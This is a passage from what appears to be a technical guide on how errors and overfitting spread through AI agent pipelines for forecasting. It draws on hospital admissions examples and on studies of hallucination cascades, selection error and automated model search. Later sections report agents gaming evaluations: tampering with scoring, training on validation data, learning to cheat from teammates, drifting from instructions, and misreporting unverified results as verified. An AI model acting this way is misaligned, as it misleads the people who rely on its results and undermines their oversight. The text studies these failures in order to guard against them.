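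Leakage is harder to spot because it improves the scores. Zhao and colleagues describe their cleaning methods as "leakage-safe", but two of the options for filling a gap, interpolation and carrying the next value back, use later values. If the gap falls just before the validation period, both put information from the first validation value into the training data. A holdout can expose the inflated scores, unless the cleaning also leaked information from the holdout.

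### Following 346 false figures through a pipeline

The most detailed measurements of this process come from financial reports. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline of four GPT-4o mini agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer, which did not have the filings, checked the narrative for internal consistency.

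For 140 questions, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures immediately after the first stage. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then tested two ways of detecting the false figures in each agent's output. GPT-4o audited the output without access to the correct answers, and a program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by the program | Detected by either |
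|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came at the first handoff, where the analyst used the false figures in calculations. In one illustration, a company's cost figure is falsely changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer attributes that increase to supply chain disruption. To check the writer's sentence, a reader has to trace it back to the original cost figure.

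Some of the drop may have occurred simply because the writer left figures out, and neither method can detect a figure that is no longer there. In a later experiment, more than a third of the false figures were missing from the final report even though nothing had checked them.

Stronger models detected more false figures, but still missed some. When Singh and Pawar tested four other models on the researcher's output, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. These models caught 71% to 98% of the false percentages but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts, many of which were plausible for a large company. A false count of 1,050 admissions would be just as plausible for a hospital that usually admits 1,000.

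### Gates at each handoff

Singh and Pawar then rebuilt the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared it with no check, with a check after the last agent, and with a gate at each handoff. A gate is a check between two stages that can correct or stop the first stage's output. These gates were programs that compared numbers with reference values and passed corrections to the next agent.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gates |
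|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of the false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The end check could only flag errors, and no later agent could correct them, so it couldn't reduce the number that survived. A fairer comparison would have let the end check send the report back for correction. In the first experiment, the number-matching program still detected 67.1% of the false figures in the final text, so such a check might have removed many of them.

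The gates also had access to reference values, which many pipelines don't have. Even so, in about a third of the cases they caught, the next agent's output contained neither the false figure nor the correct one. These omissions help explain the lower consistency scores, which didn't take the accuracy of figures into account.

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for the share of errors that survive a chain of $n$ agents. If $s_k$ is the share that escapes the gate after agent $k$, then

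$$P(\text{survival})=\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}s_k$$

Escape rates at the three gates: 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%.
Predicted survival: 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.
Measured survival: 16.2%.

The formula assumes that the gates are independent, meaning that an error that escapes the first gate is no more likely than any other to escape the second. In the experiment, the first gate caught 75.4% of the false figures and all three caught 76.9%. The second and third gates mostly found errors that the first had already found. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to rounding and changes of format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which the matching program can miss. If one gate misses a figure because of its format, an identical gate later in the pipeline is likely to miss it too.

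Both versions of the pipeline used models that are now old, and Singh and Pawar deliberately inserted large errors. The percentages may be quite different for current models and for smaller, naturally occurring mistakes.

### When later agents reduce an error

Errors can also shrink as they move along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents did not simply replace false statements with true ones.

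These agents had an advantage over those in the financial pipeline because each one received the original question and every earlier answer. They could also use their training, which may help a language model detect an earlier agent's mistake about photosynthesis. But that training doesn't include last month's admissions at one hospital, so a model would need the original series to correct the capped counts.

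Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a way to predict how strongly a system will respond to an error. Their method, called REPA, starts by running the same task with and without an inserted error. A language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much the error changes the input and output of each agent. REPA describes agent $v$ with two equations:

$$x_v^{\text{in}}=A_v f_v,\qquad x_v^{\text{out}}=M_v x_v^{\text{in}}$$

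Here $f_v$ contains the changes in the outputs of the agents that feed into agent $v$, along with the inserted error if it reaches $v$ directly. The matrix $A_v$ describes how these combine to change the agent's input, and $M_v$ describes how much of that change reaches its output. Both are matrices because REPA tracks four kinds of error, including factual errors and irrelevance, and one kind can lead to another. Yu and colleagues estimate both matrices from the paired runs. They then work through the system in order, using each agent's predicted output to predict the next agent's input.

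For a single chain and a single kind of error, the change in the final answer is the change in the first agent's output multiplied by the proportion that each later agent passes on. Suppose an error changes the first agent's output by 0.8, the second agent passes on half of the change it receives, and the third passes on 90%. The final answer changes by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. An agent that amplifies errors would have a factor above 1. The total also depends on how the agents are arranged.

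Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, using three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. REPA's predicted rankings of how strongly the systems responded had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final change directly from the inserted error. REPA was less reliable at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error that ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 across ten subject areas.

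When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the input that the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when they put it into a single agent's input. In a forecasting pipeline, the cleaned series is a shared input, since code fits every candidate model to it and may also use it for scoring. The experiment tested question answering, so the size of the effect may differ in forecasting, but an error in the cleaned series could likewise affect every branch.

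REPA can also help find the source of a fault. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and used REPA to identify it from the behaviour of the whole system. This worked 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most. An agent that works correctly can still produce a strange output if it receives a strange input. In the hospital example, the most visible mistake is the combination agent's narrow range, but widening it would not correct the capped counts.

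### Where errors enter long runs

Inserting errors on purpose shows how a mistake travels, but not where mistakes usually begin. To find that out, Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems that were answering questions or writing software. They had Claude read each run in full and identify the earliest mistake that led to the failure.

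Mistakes entered a median of 18% of the way through a run, and their consequences usually appeared much later. In 42% of runs, the mistake was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent had made something up, such as the result of a search it never performed.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on this evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the locations as verified.

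An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but this wasn't enough to solve it. In another 14, an agent only expressed uncertainty and nobody acted on it. When agents did respond, they usually made a new plan or tried again. No response fully removed the false claim from the system's working record, so the agents often returned to the same problem in a different form.

Claude also assessed which safeguards could have caught each mistake. It estimated that an independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of them, and that checking beliefs against the outside world before acting could have caught 43%. Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards, so it is unknown how many mistakes they would actually catch. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

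Human annotations give some support to Claude's reading of the runs. In 88 runs, annotators had already marked the step they considered decisive. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs, and when the two differed, Claude's was usually earlier.

### Where a check does most good

A forecasting pipeline should have its first gate immediately after the data cleaning, before any model is fitted. At that point the original series is still available for comparison, and correcting an error takes almost no work. A program can list how many values changed, by how much, and whether they were consecutive or recent. For the hospital, it would report that the cleaning lowered admissions by 250 in each of the latest four months.

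The program can't determine whether the change was right. A suitable reviewer has to look for outside information, such as news of the closure. If nobody can decide in time, the pipeline can continue with both versions of the data. With the original counts, the three models forecast 1,020, 1,228 and 1,300, which average 1,183. The rota manager can compare this with 1,030 to see how much the forecast depends on a single cleaning decision.

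A second gate should follow model selection. It should score the chosen models against both the original and the cleaned values, compare the models with a benchmark forecast, and check that every input was available at the time of each test forecast. Checking the cleaned data again at this gate would add little, just as the later gates in the financial pipeline mostly found the same errors as the first.

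A final check is still worthwhile if the reviewer has the original series. A chart with four months at 1,300 followed by a forecast of 1,030 would look wrong to almost anyone. But the reviewer must be able to send the work back to the analysis agent. If it went back only to the combination agent, that agent would average the same three forecasts and get 1,030 again.

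## What goes wrong when an agent chooses the model alone

Even with clean data, a selection agent can report a misleading score. It tries many candidate models, keeps the one with the lowest validation error and reports that error as a measure of the model's quality. But that model's error is lowest partly by chance, and the effect of chance tends to grow as the agent tries more candidates.

### Why the winning score is too good

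Suppose a hospital's selection agent compares several equally good models. Over many years, each would miss daily admissions by 8 patients on average, an MAE of 8. The agent only has each model's MAE over 26 validation weeks, which depends partly on luck. If a model's weekly MAE has a standard deviation of 2.5 patients and the weeks are independent, its 26-week average has a standard deviation of 2.5 / √26, or about 0.5 patients.

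The validation score of model $k$ is then

$$S_k=\mu+\sigma z_k$$

where $\mu$ is the true error (8), $\sigma$ is the noise in the score (0.5) and $z_k$ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the lowest of the $K$ scores. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the lowest of $K$ draws lies as far below zero, on average, as the highest lies above it. If $e_K$ is that distance, the winner's expected score is

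$$\mathrm{E}\left[\min_k S_k\right]=\mu-\sigma e_K$$

To find $e_K$, let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one draw falls below $x$. All $K$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^K$. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest draw, whose average is

$$e_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$. A computer can evaluate the integral: $e_K$ is 1.54 for 10 models, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. The product $\sigma e_K$ is the selection error, the part of the winning score that is luck and disappears on new data.

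If an agent tries 200 equally good models and keeps the one with the lowest validation error, that error will probably be too optimistic. Suppose each model has an expected mean absolute error (MAE) of 8 admissions, and the validation MAEs vary around 8 independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the 200 will on average be 2.75 standard deviations, or about 1.4 admissions, below 8. The chosen model's expected validation MAE is therefore 6.6, but its expected MAE next year is still 8.

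This calculation overstates the problem when the candidates resemble each other. They all forecast the same weeks, so an unexpected flu outbreak raises every model's error, and this shared bad luck doesn't affect which model wins. If the scores of any two models have correlation $\rho$, only the unshared part of the noise counts, and the selection error falls to

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_K$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the selection error is a little under a third of its original size:

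| Models tried | Winner's expected MAE, independent scores | Winner's expected MAE, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 7.23 | 7.76 |
| 100 | 6.75 | 7.60 |
| 200 | 6.63 | 7.57 |

Searching through 200 versions of exponential smoothing is therefore less dangerous than searching through 200 unrelated models. Luck that affects all the versions alike can still make their scores too high or too low, but the search makes neither error more likely.

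If the models really are equally good, choosing the luckiest one doesn't make the forecast worse, but its score understates its error. A rota manager who trusts that score and expects to be wrong by 6.6 patients a day will keep too few spare beds. Testing more models can also make a better one less likely to be chosen. Suppose one candidate has a true MAE of 7.5, the rest have 8, and their scores are independent. The better model is chosen about 34% of the time when there are nine others and about 8% of the time when there are 99.

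Halbert White's *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000) gives a test that accounts for every model tried. It compares the best model's lead over a benchmark forecast with the lead that the best of the same candidates would show by luck, estimated by resampling the data. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by James Smith and Robert Winkler, shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to pull noisier estimates further.

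*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes a large reanalysis of automatic tuning by Schneider and colleagues. The reanalysis found that overfitting to the validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the tuned model did worse on new data than a model with the default settings.

### Three agents search for a better forecast

The most direct test in forecasting comes from Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), Shin asked agents to improve a method for combining 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth. The usual benchmark is the simple average of the forecasts, which is hard to beat because estimating weights introduces its own errors.

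The method, which Shin had developed with Francis Diebold, drops the weaker forecasters and makes the weights of the rest more equal. With the best values for its two settings, chosen in hindsight, its RMSE was 1.400 percentage points, compared with 1.504 for the simple average. Nobody had a good rule for choosing the settings in advance, and Shin asked the agents to find one.

Shin ran three separate searches with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the model Opus 4.6. Each search started from the simple average and had a budget of about 200 trials. The agents ran 661 trials in total, scored on 65 quarterly forecasts for the end of 2000 to the end of 2016. Afterwards, Shin scored the three final methods on a holdout of 36 quarters, from 2017 to 2025.

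The table gives each method's RMSE divided by that of the simple average, so a method with a figure below 1 beats the simple average. The gap is the improvement in the search period minus the improvement on the holdout, in percentage points. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, uses a similar measure.

| Method | Trials | Search period | Holdout | Gap | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
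| Best group of up to six forecasters | – | 0.954 | 0.974 | 2.0 | 0.932 |
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 8.7 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 30.1 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 28.1 | 1.165 |

All three agents appeared to beat the simple average by a wide margin during the search. On the holdout, Run 1 kept a little over a third of its improvement, Run 2 kept about the same share of a much larger improvement, and Run 3 did worse than the simple average. Choosing by search score would still have worked well here, because Run 2 was the best in both periods, but it would have been a mistake to expect Run 2 to keep halving the error as it did in the search.

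Selection error probably explains part of these gaps, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much. The trials were neither independent nor equally good, since each agent built on its earlier results. The economy also changed. The simple average's RMSE roughly doubled on the holdout, from 1.504 to 2.979, mostly because of the pandemic. The four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of its squared error.

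The holdout results are uncertain. Shin tested whether each method was more accurate than the simple average and got p-values of 0.18 for Run 1, 0.13 for Run 2 and 0.85 for Run 3. If Run 2's method were no better than the average, a lead at least as large as the one it had would arise by luck about one time in eight. With so few quarters, the test could easily miss a real improvement.

Shin also rebuilt the whole dataset from newer official figures. The growth rates in the original sample changed by only 0.08 percentage points on average, but Run 3's holdout score fell from 1.089, clearly worse than the simple average, to 0.962, slightly better than it. The scores of the other two runs barely changed.

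### What the logs reveal about the searches

Shin kept earlier versions of each method, so he could check which parts had helped. Run 3's agent got its last big improvement by blending in a second method at 30% weight. An earlier version without the blend scored 0.870 in the search period and 1.005 on the holdout. The additions improved the search score to 0.808 but worsened the holdout score to 1.089, as one would expect if the agent was fitting noise.

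Stopping early doesn't always help, though. An early version of Run 1 scored 0.964 in the search period and 1.027 on the holdout. The final version was better on both, even though its agent had tried powers from 2 to 20 in a weighting formula and settled on 14, which looks like an accident of the sample.

Almost all of Run 2's success came from one step, which lowers the next forecast by 0.8 percentage points if the latest one was 1 point too high. Without this correction, its holdout score was 0.990, barely better than the simple average. Shin thinks the correction picks up a real tendency for errors to persist. But it needs the previous quarter's actual growth figure, which his scoring program treats as known. Official growth figures come out weeks after a quarter ends, so anyone using the method would have to check that the figure arrives before the forecast is due. The holdout can't test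 this because it uses the same timing.

The agents also drifted from their instructions. Shin told them to find a way of choosing the two settings and wrote, "Do not try to combine with other methods." He also told them to try "more radical approaches" if they ran out of ideas. All three began with the settings and moved on when progress slowed. Run 2's agent ended with a ranking of forecasters that had little to do with the original method. Run 3's agent stayed closest to the assignment and produced the worst result on the holdout, so drift isn't always bad for accuracy. But a hospital that has approved a particular kind of model may not want its agent to switch to another.

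Opus 4.6 may also have learned about the holdout years in training. The agents wrote general rules rather than forecasts for particular quarters, so this knowledge could help only indirectly, for example by making a model favour rules that adapt quickly to a shock like the pandemic. Shin regards the holdout as a safeguard and doesn't claim it proves anything. A cleaner test would use only quarters after the model's training, but collecting another 36 would take nine years.

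### A protocol for automated search

Shin adapted his protocol from an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and added the holdout. It works like this:

1. The researcher writes a contract that sets the goal, the rules and the number of trials. Shin's was about 835 words long.
2. The researcher fixes an evaluator, a program that runs the agent's method at each past date, gives it only earlier data and returns one score.
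3. The agent edits a single script, which contains the forecasting method, and runs the evaluator.
4. The agent records the score and a description of the attempt in a log. It then keeps the change if the score improved and reverses it if not.
5. The agent repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.
6. The researcher scores the final method once on the holdout, which the agent has never had.

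Each part addresses a different failure:

| Part | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written contract | Someone changes the goal after seeing the results | The agent may drift from instructions that no program can check |
| Locked evaluator | The agent drops difficult periods, changes the measure or uses later data | The measure itself may be a bad one |
| One editable script | The agent makes changes elsewhere that nobody notices | The script can contain any method at all |
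| Complete log | Nobody knows how many attempts failed | Someone has to read it |
| Holdout scored once | Selection error inflates the reported accuracy | A short holdout gives an uncertain answer |

The statistics also depend on the log. White's test uses the results of every candidate, including the failures, and even the simple formula requires $K$. In Shin's searches, the agents kept only 149 of their 661 changes, so a report of only the final methods would have omitted the other 512 attempts. The order of step 4 matters too, because an agent that recorded only the changes it kept would leave no record of the rest.

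The lock on Shin's evaluator was fairly weak. The agents could have edited the evaluator, but anyone could have detected the change afterwards and thrown out the result. The agents also had internet access and could have downloaded the holdout figures. Shin recommends cutting off that access or restricting the agents' file permissions.

The holdout can be used only once. If the researcher sees that Run 3 failed, asks its agent for a better method and scores the new one on the same 36 quarters, those quarters become part of the search. Picking the best of three finished runs by their holdout scores is also a small search, with an $e_K$ of 0.85, so the researcher would need more data for an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy.

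### Ranking by the wrong measure

A locked evaluator can consistently select the wrong model if its measure doesn't match the purpose of the forecast. For example, TimeSeriesScientist ranks models by MAPE, which favours forecasts that are too low.

Suppose a hospital admits 40 patients on half of its days and 80 on the other half, and nobody can tell in advance which kind of day is coming. One model always forecasts 40, another 60 and another 80. The last column of the table assumes that each patient above the forecast costs the hospital three times as much as each bed left empty.

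| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | Average staffing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 28.3 | 25% | 60 |
| 60 | 20 | 20.0 | 37.5% | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 28.3 | 50% | 20 |

MAE does not distinguish between the three models, and RMSE is lowest for the middle one. MAPE is lowest for the forecast of 40, which leaves the wards short of staff on every busy day and is the most expensive of the three.

This happens because MAPE divides each miss by the actual value. A forecast of 60 misses by 20 patients on both kinds of day, but that is a 50% error on a quiet day and only 25% on a busy one. A model can therefore lower its MAPE by forecasting quiet days more accurately, even if its forecasts for busy days are poor. For a series that can't go below zero, a forecast that is too low is wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage.

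The size of the bias depends on how unpredictable the series is. For values that follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for positive quantities, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is

$$\hat{y}=m\,e^{-s^2}$$

where $m$ is the median and $s$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the values. With $s=0.2$, roughly 20% variation around the median, the best forecast by MAPE is 4% too low. With $s=0.5$, it is 22% too low. So MAPE does little harm for a steady series such as a whole country's electricity demand, but it can badly distort the choice for a small ward or a slow-selling product.

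A hospital that knows how much overstaffing matters relative to understaffing can weight the two errors accordingly in the evaluator. If it doesn't know, RMSE is a reasonable choice when large misses matter most, and MAE otherwise. Someone should set the measure in the contract before the search starts, whichever it is, because choosing among measures after seeing the scores gives an agent another way to select a model that did well by chance.

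### Leakage and the best-looking model

Leakage inflates a model's validation score. An analyst examining a single model may notice that the score is suspiciously good, but an automatic search selects the model because of that score.

An agent might smooth the admissions series with a seven-day average centred on each day. The smoothed value for Monday then includes the actual counts from Monday to Thursday. Suppose a model with this leak has a validation MAE of 5, while 199 models without it have a true MAE of 8. The best of those 199 will score about 6.6 by luck, so the agent will almost always choose the model with the leak. Trying more candidates increases the chance that at least one of them contains such a mistake. On the morning of the real forecast, the counts for Monday to Thursday don't exist yet, so the model loses its advantage.

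Mistakes in the scoring code have a similar effect. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents from Meta that write machine-learning programs for data-science contests. In some searches, a bug produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data. No correctly scored program could beat that, so those searches made no further progress.

The locked evaluator prevents much of this by giving the script only data from before each forecast date. A simple test for code that handles the full series is to replace every value after the forecast date with nonsense and run the forecast again. If the forecast changes, the code uses later data. This test would expose the centred average, but it can't detect what a language model remembers from its training or whether an older figure in the file is a revision published after the forecast date.

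### How often agents overfit

Shin's experiment had only three runs. Larger studies of agents that build other kinds of machine-learning models are more reassuring, though they don't use short time series.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agents on 30 contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions, and ranked the results against the human entries. When the agents designed their own validation, performance peaked early and then declined, a pattern earlier researchers had also seen and called overfitting. In the new version, every program was scored on the same validation data, the agents saw only the score, and the final choice was based on a separate dataset. After 72 hours, this version ranked 18 to 20 percentile points higher and was still improving.

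Hambardzumyan and colleagues then chose the final program by the scores that had guided the search, and the results were almost as good. They conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, such as lucky data splits and bugs, and not from the agents overfitting to the data. Selection error explains this. The luck in the scores is mostly independent when each program gets its own validation split, but much of it is shared when all programs use the same split, which raises $\rho$ and reduces the selection error. A selection agent should therefore score every candidate on the same past weeks.

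Bertran, Roth and Wu gave Claude agents up to several hundred attempts on each of eight tasks, including recognising images and modelling text. When the agents saw only their validation scores, they didn't noticeably overfit on any task. To test whether the winning methods were simple, the researchers gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method in no more than 32 tokens (roughly 20 to 25 words), but not the validation data or the original code. The fresh agent came close to or beat the original score in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can't contain much information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

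The result was very different when the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, often because the agent had trained its model on the validation examples. Fresh agents working from the short descriptions could not reproduce any of these 38 inflated scores, and they also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

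The same researchers also tested a way to limit overfitting during the search. After each attempt, the agent learns only whether it has beaten its best score so far. On all eight tasks this worked at least as well as giving the full score. It also makes it possible to calculate a margin of error that allows for the search. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin at the $j$-th improvement is

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},\qquad N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

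where $n$ is the number of validation cases, $T$ is the maximum number of attempts and $\delta_j$ is the accepted chance of being wrong at that improvement. $N_j$ counts the possible sequences of "better" and "not better" that the agent could have seen by then. More sequences mean more ways for luck to steer the search.

For the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, $N_7$ is about 14 million. The margin is 4.7 percentage points with 5,000 validation cases and 41 percentage points with 65, the number of quarters in Shin's search.

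This is why the reassuring results don't transfer easily to forecasting. The eight tasks had at least 5,000 validation cases each, so there was little chance of choosing a model that had scored well by luck. A hospital with 26 validation weeks has a much noisier score, and the dependence between neighbouring weeks makes it noisier still. An electricity company with hourly data from thousands of meters is in a better position, though a single heatwave would affect all of its meters at once.

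### Agents that game the evaluation

Some agents improve a score without doing the task any better, which AI researchers call reward hacking. A selection agent could do this by removing difficult weeks from the validation data or copying the known outcomes into its script. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls such behaviour cheating in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, without implying that the model intends to deceive anyone. The report warns that cheating can make evaluations overstate what a model can do.

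How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports that agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios and counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

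None of these scenarios involves forecasting, so the rates for a selection agent could be higher or lower. But even a low rate matters in a long search. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each of 200 trials, the chance of at least one cheat would be about 80%, and the search would tend to keep a trial with a cheat because of its good score. Trials in a real search are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration.

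Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, with no earlier submissions to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Of those that saw that an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

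This is a problem for Shin's protocol, in which the agent reads the log to learn from earlier attempts. If an attempt cheats by copying the outcomes into the script, its description and excellent score stay in the log as an example, even when someone has marked it as invalid. A sensible precaution is to keep the complete log for people and give the agent a copy without the cheating attempts. Vaid did not test this, but the results suggest that marking an attempt as invalid isn't enough.

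Blocking the agent's access to the evaluator is more reliable than telling the agent not to tamper with it. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system, a separate program scores each submission in its own isolated environment, and the agent never has the correct answers. A forecasting team can do the same by running the evaluator on a machine that the agent can't access.

### Different conclusions from the same data

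Two honest agents can also make different choices and reach different answers. Shin's agents had the same contract, data and starting script but produced three quite different methods.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They gave agents a dataset and a hypothesis, such as that football referees show more red cards to players with darker skin, and asked them to estimate the effect and judge whether the data supported the hypothesis. Across 4,946 runs with three datasets and four language models, the agents often reached different judgements. For a question about television news and political views, some valid analyses found a positive effect and others a negative one. The differences came from ordinary decisions, such as which variables to adjust for and which years to pool.

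The researchers told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. Depending on the dataset, the second group was 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to find support. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect. An AI auditor read the record of every run and rejected a third of the runs, including 57% of those with the strongest encouragement. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences but did not remove them, because many of the remaining analyses were defensible.

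The evidence is mixed on whether an agent's prior beliefs affect its conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data in four fields, including public health. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an anti-immigration prompt changed how Claude Code and Codex analysed data on immigration and social policy but did not shift their overall estimates or verdicts. That study used one question and 20 runs, so it can't rule out an effect elsewhere.

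The agents in the experiment were testing hypotheses. Forecasts can eventually be checked against the outcome, and in the meantime a rolling evaluation can test many methods on past outcomes. But the hospital's agent still has to decide whether to use all three years of data, whether to treat holidays separately and which measure to minimise. If the rota manager asks for "a model that shows we can manage with fewer beds", that request is similar to the encouragement the agents received in the experiment.

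A team can measure this variation by running the selection agent several times with the same instructions. If five runs choose different models but all forecast between 50 and 54 admissions, the choice of model hardly matters. If the forecasts range from 45 to 70, a team that ran the agent only once would have missed most of the uncertainty. The team should decide how to use the five forecasts before seeing them, because picking a favourite afterwards would be another round of model selection.

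### People search too

Analysts tried many models and reported the best one long before agents existed. In the original study of football referees, 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not. An analyst who tries 20 models by hand rarely writes down all 20. Shin's agents left a record of every attempt, which is more than most published forecasting studies provide.

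The number of trials may also matter less than it seems. Under the formula for independent scores, the selection error is 1.87σ for 20 trials and 2.75σ for 200, so ten times as many trials increase the error by only about half. Heavy searching by people has also done little harm in some settings. Bertran, Roth and Wu cite a review of more than a hundred Kaggle contests, in which thousands of people had repeatedly checked their scores on one dataset. The review found little evidence of serious overfitting in the final rankings on fresh data.

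Agents do, however, make it easier to repeat the search. A person who has spent a week on 20 models is unlikely to start again just because the forecast is unwelcome, but a manager can rerun an agent overnight until it produces one that fits the budget. An agent can also write new methods, as Run 2's did, so its candidate models may be less alike than a person's, and the chance errors in their scores may be less correlated.

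The better comparison is between searches that have a log and a holdout and searches that don't, whether an agent or a person runs them. Both safeguards take little effort for an agent, which can write the log itself. Keeping a complete log is tedious for a person, but using a holdout takes no more effort than it does for an agent, so a hospital that requires a holdout from its selection agent has little reason to exempt its analysts.

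## When combining forecasts helps

When a search picks the forecasting model with the best score, that score is partly luck. A combination agent can avoid depending on that one model by averaging several models' forecasts. The average is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts and sometimes more accurate than all of them. Averaging helps more when the models make different mistakes.

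### Why an average can beat its members

Suppose three models forecast 44, 53 and 59 hospital admissions for Monday, and the hospital admits 50 patients. The forecasts are off by 6, 3 and 9. Their average, 52, is off by only 2 because the low forecast partly offsets the two high ones.

An identity shows how much the misses cancel. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. For $n$ forecasts $f_i$ with average $\bar f$, and an actual value $y$,

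$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. This follows from writing each forecast's error as $(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$, where $f_i$ is the forecast, $\bar f$ is the average and $y$ is the outcome, then squaring it and averaging over the forecasts. The cross term disappears because the differences $f_i-\bar f$ sum to zero.

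The squared error of an average forecast equals the mean squared error of its members minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. For example, if three forecasts have errors of −6, 3 and 9, their mean squared error is (36 + 9 + 81) / 3 = 42 and their spread is (64 + 1 + 49) / 3 = 38. The squared error of their average is therefore 42 − 38 = 4, or 2².

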